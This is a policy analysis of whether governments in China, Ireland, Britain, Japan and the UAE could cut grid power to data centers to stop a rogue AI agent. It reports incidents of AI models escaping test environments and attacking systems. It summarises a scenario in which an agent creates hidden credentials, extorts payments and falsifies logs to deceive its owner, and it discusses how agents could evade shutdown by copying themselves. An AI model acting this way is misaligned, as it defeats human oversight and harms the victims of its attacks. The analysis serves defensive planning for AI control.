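The Measures allow rationing only during a shortage, so they would not cover an AI agent attacking hospitals when there is enough power. China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, revised in 2024, is broader. It lets the authorities handling a public security incident control the supply of electricity, gas, fuel and water in a particular area. They could therefore stop diesel deliveries and shut off the gas as well as cut grid power. A company might argue that an escaped AI agent is not a public security incident, but a court would be very unlikely to block the order during the attack.

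### What China did in 2021 and 2022

China's campaign against Bitcoin mining is probably the closest precedent for cutting power to computers because of what they compute. On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown. On June 18, authorities in Sichuan province told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects by June 20. It was the rainy season, when Sichuan's dams often produce more electricity than the province can use, so a power shortage was not the reason.

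Once the province had decided, the cut took two days. Getting the province to decide took much longer, partly because mining used surplus hydropower that would otherwise have earned nothing.

That September, a coal shortage and a rush to meet energy-saving targets led about 20 provinces to ration electricity. Apple and Tesla suppliers near Shanghai stopped work for several days. In the northeast, households and traffic lights lost power, often without warning. At a foundry in Liaoning, 23 workers went to the hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning after a power cut stopped the ventilation. This is strong evidence that provinces and grid companies can cut off large numbers of customers quickly, but also that a hurried cut can do serious harm. The 2023 Measures now forbid provinces to ration customers indiscriminately in the name of energy-saving targets.

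Sichuan had a real power shortage the following summer. Xu and Wang (2023), in *A decision framework for orderly power utilization*, attribute the strain on China's grid that year to unusual heat, which left the southwest short of hydropower while demand rose in the east. On August 14, 2022, Sichuan ordered factories in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production from the next day, and it later extended the shutdown.

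### Which data centers would a province protect?

The Measures require provinces to protect telecommunications, hospitals, financial institutions, military industry and "national key projects". They don't mention data centers, but state telecom companies own many of them, and others are in the eight computing hubs of East Data, West Computing, a national program to move more computing to western regions with cheaper power. Both groups would have a good claim to protection. An old, inefficient data center would have a weaker one, because provinces must first cut power to customers that waste energy.

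Local plans also favor growing industries. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's plan for the winter of 2024, *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2024 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案》的通知* (2025), gives priority to companies in strategic emerging industries, which normally include AI. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's plan for the same year, *深圳市 2024 年电力负荷管理实施方案*, lists economic growth first among its four aims and grid security last.

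These priorities apply to shortages, but they show what local officials care about. If Beijing wanted to switch off a local AI company's flagship data center, city officials might ask for proof, suggest a smaller cut or wait for a written order. The central government can overrule a province and appoints the officials who run it, so it would probably win any argument that lasted more than a few days, but an AI emergency might not last that long. Cutting power to the Inner Mongolia computing hub could be especially difficult because the regional government also owns the grid company.

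New direct lines will also weaken the grid companies' control. In May 2025, the central government issued rules for lines that run straight from a wind or solar farm to a single customer. In projects that also connect to the grid, the customer must get at least 30% of its electricity from the farm. Normally the customer or the generating company pays for the line, so the switch on it may not belong to the grid company.

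For a 500 MW campus, 30% is an average of 150 MW, enough for about 75,000 processors at the ratio used earlier. The supply would stop on a still night unless the site had large batteries, but one AI system might need only 10 MW. Officials would also have to open the switch on the direct line, using the emergency law if the owner refused.

### Ireland's small grid

Ireland looks like an easy place to cut off a data center. The state owns EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, nearly all of ESB, which owns the wires, and the gas network. Data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 875 MW, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025.

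The Central Statistics Office (CSO), which publishes these figures, does not have a ready-made list of data centers. Its staff identify them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and examining customers with high consumption. An official trying to find a site quickly should call EirGrid or ESB's network company, which know their large customers.

Ireland's small grid limits how much demand it could cut at once. The operators for the Republic and Northern Ireland, which share one system, have aimed to keep at least about 23 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in spinning machines, and to keep the frequency, normally 50 Hz, from changing by more than 1 Hz per second. By the formula used earlier, disconnecting 875 MW of demand at the lowest level of stored energy would raise the frequency at a rate of 0.875 × 50 / (2 × 23), or about 0.95 Hz per second, which is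 almost at the limit. Disconnecting one 100 MW site would raise it about a ninth as fast, so EirGrid could do that at any time, but it would have to disconnect the whole industry in stages.

EirGrid's legal powers over customers are for protecting the grid. A 2017 EU regulation lets it order manual disconnections to keep a grid emergency from getting worse. A dangerous customer on a healthy grid is not that kind of emergency, so the government would probably have to persuade a judge or pass a new law to cut off its power. Ireland's parliament moved quickly on its first emergency Covid law in March 2020, but passing it still took days, which would be slow during an AI attack.

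### The Irish rule on generators

Irish regulators worried for years that data centers would cause blackouts. In November 2021, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the grid operators to connect a data center only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the result as a de facto moratorium.

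The CRU replaced this policy on December 12, 2025. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that new data centers must have power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that match their demand. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) says the criteria apply above 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 MW, and also require new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's yearly demand. O'Neill and Loughrey's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* explains that the plants must take part in the electricity market, so they add to the country's supply instead of running only during outages.

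This makes sense for security of supply, because a 100 MW data center brings 100 MW of new capacity and can cover its own demand when the grid is short. But cutting grid power may not stop a new site, because it may be able to run at full power for as long as it has fuel.

The rule may also replace a tool that would have helped. In the draft, the requirement for generation or storage would have removed "Mandatory Demand Curtailment", the operators' power to make data centers reduce demand (Matheson, *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections*, 2025). Operators would instead have received new discretionary powers to ask for flexibility. The final version mostly follows the draft but makes some important changes (Matheson, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, 2026).

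How much the rule weakens a cut depends on what the company builds:

- **A gas plant on the site** could power all the computers after EirGrid opened the breaker, if the company had built it to run without the grid. The state's gas company would have to close its valve too.
- **Batteries** would run the site for a few hours and then stop.
- **A plant nearby with its own grid connection** would not help the data center at all, because the power could reach the computers only through the breaker that EirGrid had opened.

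The CRU could favor plants outside the data center's fence, which would keep most of the benefit for security of supply while giving up much less control. A nearby plant adds the same capacity to the grid as one on the site. The company would object that it also wants the plant as a backup, but it can keep ordinary generators for that.

The new policy covers only new connection applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). The existing data centers behind the 23% figure mostly have the usual diesel backup, so cutting grid power would work better on them than on the sites that replace them.

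### The United Kingdom's broader emergency powers

Private companies own the wires in Great Britain. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which the government has owned since 2024, balances the grid and can instruct those companies to disconnect demand.

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* gives the UK Energy Secretary a more precise power than any in Ireland. The minister can direct a company with an electricity license to do, "or not to do, a particular thing" to reduce the effects of a civil emergency. Opening the breaker to one data center campus would fit those words. The company must comply regardless of its other duties under the Act, and the minister can forbid it to disclose the direction, which would help avoid warning the AI system or its owner. The minister must consult the company first, but the section doesn't set a minimum time for this, so a phone call might be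 enough.

However, a civil emergency has to be one that, in the minister's opinion, "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies". An agent attacking hospitals doesn't obviously meet that definition. But a minister could reasonably think that an agent able to break into hospitals might break into power companies next, and a British court would probably be slow to overrule that opinion during an attack. The American emergency power has no comparable "may be likely" wording.

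The official plan for using this power is designed for shortages. The UK government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) divides customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects the blocks in turn for three hours at a time. It aims to share the hardship as equally as possible, so following it would cut power to thousands of homes along with the data center, and then reconnect the data center. To disconnect only the data center, the minister would need to write a separate direction.

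If section 96 didn't apply, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to health services, so an attack on hospitals would qualify even if the grid were unaffected. Emergency regulations can requisition property and ban activities, which would cover a site's own generators. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used these powers, and ministers would have to show that existing laws were too slow or too weak.

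### A British law for AI emergencies?

Some British lawmakers want a shutdown power written specifically for AI. In June 2026, the House of Commons debated a proposed clause that would make it possible for ministers to order a data center or an AI system shut down (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system was compromising important networks and posed a catastrophic risk.

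The clause covers most of what American law lacks. Data centers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

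But it applies only if the AI system is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 was internal, so a similar escape from a British data center might not be covered.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for similar emergency powers in September. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). On October 12 it softened its position somewhat and said it would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later, a government amendment proposed changes that would help officials learn how AI incidents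 happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Neither of the last two sources mentions a power to shut down a data center.

The government also wants to build more data centers. It estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centers today, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Under the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "strategic" sites that pass five tests can get help reaching the front of the queue for grid power and, in exceptional cases, temporary on-site generation. One test covers security, including sharing information with the government. Ministers could add a working shutdown procedure, with a lock on any temporary generators, to that test before they settle the definition of "strategic".

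### Japan

Ten regional companies own Japan's grids. The government has controlled the largest of their parent companies, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), since rescuing it after the Fukushima disaster. In a shortage, the industry minister can order large customers to use less electricity.

Japan used both voluntary and forced cuts in 2011. Three days after the March earthquake, the utility TEPCO began rolling blackouts across its region. A ministerial order that took effect on July 1 required customers of 500 kW or more around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15%, with easier targets for data centers and some other users that run around the clock. Customers turned down their own equipment, and those who deliberately ignored the order faced a penalty of up to 1 million yen, about $12,500 at the time. A law like this is a poor emergency stop because it applies only during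 a shortage and relies on customers to obey.

Japan's 2025 cyberdefense law fits an AI attack better. It lets the police, and in some cases the military, get into servers used for serious cyberattacks and disable them. They would do this over the network, so they would need a way into the machines but would not have to cut the power. The law is due to take full effect in 2027.

### The United Arab Emirates

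Abu Dhabi may have the shortest chain of command for cutting power of any place with a very large AI site. The emirate's government controls the companies that buy, transmit and distribute its electricity. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, the company building a 5 GW AI campus there. OpenAI plans to use the first gigawatt. The same small group could decide on a cut, order the utility to make it and tell G42 to keep the backup generators off.

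This helps only if they want to stop the system. The campus is one of the country's most important investments, and those who give the order would lose by it. No independent regulator or court is likely to make them give it. The United States would have some influence, because American companies will use the campus and its advanced chips need American export licenses, but threatening to withhold future chips would not stop the ones already running.

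### Does one owner mean a faster stop?

A power cutoff is easier to carry out when the state owns the companies involved. In Ireland or Abu Dhabi, the government can reach everyone who controls the grid supply through companies it owns, and a utility doesn't have to fear that its shareholders will pay for an official's mistake. But most of the delay comes from finding a lawful reason and persuading whoever decides, and state ownership helps much less with either.

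State ownership of the grid doesn't necessarily make it easier for a government to cut power to a data center. Ireland's grid is state-owned, but when the grid isn't under strain, the government would have trouble finding a legal power to disconnect a site because its computers are dangerous. In Britain, where private companies own the grid, a minister could probably order one of them to disconnect a site the same day.

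China's government owns the grid and has the legal power to cut supply, so it could probably make the fastest forced cut of the five if the national leadership wanted one. Its campaign against Bitcoin mining suggests that the delay would be in getting the province to act. Abu Dhabi might be even faster if its leaders agreed. Neither is much of a model for other governments, since they are fast partly because their courts can't block a cut. Britain has a better model, in which a named minister can act under a broad definition of an emergency, and judges and Parliament review the decision afterwards.

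### Cutting one country out of several

A government can cut power only inside its own country. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centers in Ireland and many other countries. If one of these companies were hosting a dangerous agent in Dublin, London and Abu Dhabi, the British site might lose power within hours and the Irish one after several days, while a cut at the Abu Dhabi site would depend on a few people there. No official has authority over all three, so, as with the four American sites, a full shutdown would take as long as the slowest government took to act.

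The Bitcoin crackdown gives a rough idea of what cutting power to AI data centers would do. Worldwide mining capacity fell by about half in the weeks around the Sichuan order, then recovered by the end of the year as miners shipped machines abroad and competitors expanded. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China was back to more than a fifth of the world total by September, apparently through hidden operations. Moving hardware took miners months, but an AI model is a set of files, so a company with spare processors in another country could restart it much sooner.

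The same limit has come up in the British debate, where Kelly reports the objection that a kill switch would still leave British firms dependent on foreign technology. A British minister could cut power to every data center in the country without affecting a model in Virginia that British hospitals were using, or an agent there that was attacking them.

Cutting power in one country is more useful when the company can't easily replace the computing it does there. The clearest example is a training run on one very large cluster, and few countries have a site that big. The United States has far more computing capacity than any other country, so an American cut would leave a company with the least remaining capacity. Any other country would have to make its cut part of an agreement with the other countries where the company operates.

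The Irish and British grid operators, EirGrid and NESO, already have some of the connections this would need. They trade power through undersea cables, and their control room staff talk routinely. They could agree to open two breakers at the same minute. But a British direction doesn't bind EirGrid, so Ireland would need its own legal order before its dispatcher could act.

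## If the power went off, would the AI system stop?

Every computer on the campus stops if officials get their order, the utility opens the breakers, and the generators stay off. But the same AI system may still be running in other buildings or countries, and someone may be able to restart it from a saved copy. The effect of a cut therefore depends mostly on how many copies exist and whether officials know where they are.

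| Target | What a cut achieves | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A training run on one campus | The run halts, and the developer loses the work since the last checkpoint | Until power returns or the developer finds another large cluster |
| An agent running at one known site | The agent stops | Until power returns or someone starts it elsewhere |
| A model served from many sites | The model loses one site's share of its capacity | Seconds or minutes, until software sends the requests elsewhere |
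| Copies on unknown machines | Nothing | No effect |

### Training runs

A power cut works best against a training run, because few clusters are large enough to take over the work. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run and the campus loses power on day 40. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, the developer loses at most an hour of work, worth up to $1.8 million for 600,000 processors at $3 an hour each. The delay is a much larger setback. If the developer moves the run to a cluster half the size, the remaining 50 days of work will take 100 days.

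Checkpoints saved during training survive a power cut, and anyone who has one can run the partly trained model on far less hardware than training required. If the danger comes from what the model can already do, officials need to control the saved copies as well as the power supply.

### Models served from many sites

Suppose instead that a developer serves a model from ten sites that share the work equally. If officials cut power to one site, each of the other nine has to do about 11% more work. Users might notice slower replies, or they might not notice any change. To stop the model this way, officials would have to cut power to all ten sites, some of which may be abroad. A willing developer could stop the model at all ten from its own offices.

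An agent is even less likely to depend on one building. It combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and run anywhere on the internet. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can use another's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

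Even if the agent switched to another model after a power cut, that model might be less capable or refuse to take part in an attack, especially if the agent had relied on a model trained for attacks. If the agent was attacking hospitals, a cut that left it with a weaker model would still help them.

### Copies nobody can find

Officials who don't know which machines hold a copy of the AI system won't know which breakers to open. Colgan and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis, but they write that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Moving to almost any device is more plausible for a harness than for the largest models, which need specialized processors, though many buildings have enough of those processors to run such a model.

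Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cut trivial and a global one almost impossible, told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far if defenders know where the system is running.

How long a power cut's effect lasts also depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as automated systems that interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones. An accidental loss of control ends when something breaks the connections between the systems, so even a brief power cut might be enough. An adversarial system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, in which case a cut would only give people time to look for them.

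### Six responses, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues' white paper arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, which the table below summarizes. A deployer is the company that puts a model to use.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
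| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Many companies must act, one missed path is a problem, and the law fits badly |
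| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the agent has computers outside the United States |

The grid cut comes last because it is the least precise response and the most expensive. Officials would need it only if the other responses failed, and the white paper gives four ways that could happen. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to act. The AI system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. An AI system could cause any of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues warn against treating all four together as an unlikely coincidence.

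Their main example is an agent that a mid-sized company builds for commercial cyber operations. The company licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building that rents space and power to many companies. The license restricts what the company may build but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to the systems of a few hundred organizations and creates new credentials for itself. Nobody has a full list of these credentials, so rung 2 fails too. The agent then extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, while false logs keep its owner from noticing.

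In this example, cutting grid power may not be the best option, because the colocation operator can usually switch off one customer's cabinets and leave the rest of the building running. This is a more precise form of rung 4. A grid cut would be necessary only if the operator refused, could not be reached, or had lost control of its own systems.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. In their summary, they highlight the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Because of those uncertainties, they conclude that officials could not act swiftly within the law. In their example, the agent would be hard to locate because its owner's records are false, so investigators would have to start from the victims and trace the attack back to a rented cabinet.

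### How long would the whole process take?

Suppose an AI agent begins attacking hospitals from a campus that draws a gigawatt, and the companies running it don't help. The times below are counted from the first attack and are rough estimates based on the incidents and examples in this and earlier sections.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the danger | 1 hour | 9 days | 6 weeks |
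| Locating the site | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 week |
| Obtaining the order | 1 hour | 1 day | 6 weeks |
| Ramping down | Under 1 minute | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Waiting out on-site supply | None | 32 hours | 13 days, or no limit with pipeline gas |
| Total | A little over 2 hours | About 12 days | 15 weeks or more |

Recognition takes up almost three-quarters of the time in the middle case. The nine-day figure comes from the Hugging Face attack, which began on July 11, 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The slow figure is consistent with the white paper's example, in which the agent works unnoticed for several weeks. Companies may also be slow to believe what they see. If Anyone Builds It claims that developers who observed models planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that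 make up a model, found reasons to dismiss each incident. The page is part of a campaign against building such systems, so its account is not neutral.

Automatic monitoring could help people recognize an emergency much faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Nobody would need to cut the power if the procedures worked. Even if they only raised an alarm, officials would hear of the danger within minutes if the company told them.

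Finding the site is quick if the host confirms that the agent is on its campus, and slow if the agent runs under another company's account. Getting the order could take an hour if the utility acts on its own authority, or about a day if a governor must sign it. The six-week figure is roughly how long Apple and the FBI argued over a locked phone without a final ruling.

In the middle case, the shutdown takes about 80 hours after people recognize the danger, and 32 of those hours are spent waiting for the diesel to run out. The other steps can overlap. For example, lawyers can draft the order while investigators confirm the site. But the diesel only starts to run down once the breaker opens. Opening the breaker takes three minutes out of 12 days, so a faster switch would save almost no time.

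The agent can also keep attacking while the generators run. Cutting the campus's network connections at the same time as the power would limit these attacks, even if one or two paths stayed open. In the fast case, the agent would still have about two hours to copy itself elsewhere.

### What else would stop?

A power cut does the least damage to outsiders at a campus that one company uses only for training. That company loses money and time, but few others notice. But many customers share a colocation building or a cloud campus, and Vermeer told USA Today that cutting them all off exposes the company to liability and angry customers. IT Brew warns that shutting down an AI model could also disrupt critical services that rely on it.

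The cut could harm the same hospitals it was meant to protect if their records or scheduling software ran in the building. Large services often keep a second copy at another site, but a small clinic's supplier may not. The hosting company has a list of these customers, but a utility doesn't, and asking for it could reveal the plan.

The failure of one facility can disrupt services far away. On November 13, 2026, a router installation at a Federal Aviation Administration radio site in Arkansas apparently overloaded a government communications system. Flights across the country stayed on the ground for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). The incident involved neither a power cut nor a data center, but the failure of a data center campus that hosts critical services could spread in a similar way.

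### The danger of a false alarm

Three days later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that advanced AI might be behind a series of failures at the FAA, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. He credited the theory to an unnamed expert and gave no technical evidence. Outlook India reports that investigations and company statements pointed to separate technical faults. The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article presented the remarks as the start of a White House admission that AI was causing the failures.

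Mullin did not call for a shutdown or blame a particular system. But if the expert had named a campus and Mullin could have cut its power quickly and lawfully, he might have caused another outage on top of the ones people already faced.

A simple rule shows how sure officials should be before they cut:

cut if p × s × D > C

Here p is the probability that the campus is running the dangerous system, s is the probability that the cut would stop it, D is the damage it would otherwise do, and C is the cost of the cut. Suppose the attack would cause $2 billion in damage and the cut would cost $200 million, most of it to other customers. If the cut has a 50% chance of working, officials should act once they are more than 20% sure that the campus is running the system. If the system probably has copies elsewhere and the chance is only 10%, the cut has no net benefit even if they are certain.

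These amounts are invented, and money is a poor measure of what happens to patients on either side. The rule also assumes that officials can estimate s, which they may know even less about than p. Still, the rule helps explain why the same evidence could justify cutting power to a training campus but not to a shared building, because a cut at the campus is more likely to work and harms fewer people.

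### The case for keeping it as one layer

The main argument for keeping the power cut as an option is that it would fail for different reasons than other safeguards. If five safeguards each failed one time in five, independently, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 times. An adversarial AI system would make joint failure much more likely because several safeguards depend on software and credentials that it could compromise, although a padlocked switch does not. Backup diesel generators and lawsuits could still undermine a power cut, but an AI system would have more trouble arranging those in advance than compromising software.

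The independence is only partial. No safeguard helps if nobody notices the danger, and an AI system that can deceive a developer may also be able to deceive a governor.

An outside switch also helps when a company has its own kill switch and won't use it. Vermeer told USA Today that it may never be rational for the people in charge to use a kill switch if they are not liable for failing to. He also sees problems with giving the decision to the government, because whoever decides has to be quick and fairly certain, and the company knows its own system better. A utility's breaker is therefore more useful as a backup to the company's decision than as a replacement for it.

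Gruetzemacher adds that preparing for a shutdown can deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would face more uncertainty if people could credibly shut down what it needs. Officials would also be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that hospitals and food supplies could cope. Deterrence works only against a system that plans ahead and knows about the preparations, so it has little relevance to an accident.

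*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that energy is most useful as a safety lever where dangerous AI depends on large, visible sites that need permission to operate. Regulators could use that permission to require disclosure and monitoring long before an emergency. Knowing which companies run what on a campus would shorten the search for an AI agent, even if the power were never cut.

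### The case against relying on it

People who think they can always pull the plug may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Officials at the UK Foreign Office asked the author of *Can't we just unplug it?* almost exactly that question. The essay describes six properties that can make a system hard to unplug:

- It gains power too quickly for people to react.
- People don't notice its power or the harm it will do.
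- It has no single point of failure.
- People depend on it and resist losing it.
- It can defend itself.
- It can copy itself or expand.

Any one property can be sufficient if the system has enough of it. The essay says faster ways to shut down servers or data centers may be "a minor palliative" and concludes that the most reliable protection is to avoid building systems that people can't unplug.

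TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion column by a software company executive, argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two incidents from 2026. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests that the company had wrongly connected to the internet. In the other, more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded to the RubyGems code library in May, and researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The column says it would have been more useful to know which credentials and networks the agents could reach, and to be able to revoke their access without stopping anything else.

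The column is right about prevention, but an emergency stop is for ending an incident already under way. The column is more convincing on priorities, because governments have limited time and money, and most incidents so far have been the kind that better monitoring and tighter access could stop. The current proposals also leave it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified, as Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

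The option to cut power could lead to false confidence. If a regulator allowed a riskier AI system to operate because its campus could lose power, people could be less safe than if the option didn't exist. A drill would make that mistake less likely. A utility could time each step at a campus that was already shutting down for maintenance and send the results to the officials who approve new systems. If the generators kept the computers running for 32 hours, those officials would know not to rely on a power cut to stop an attack that could be over in an afternoon.
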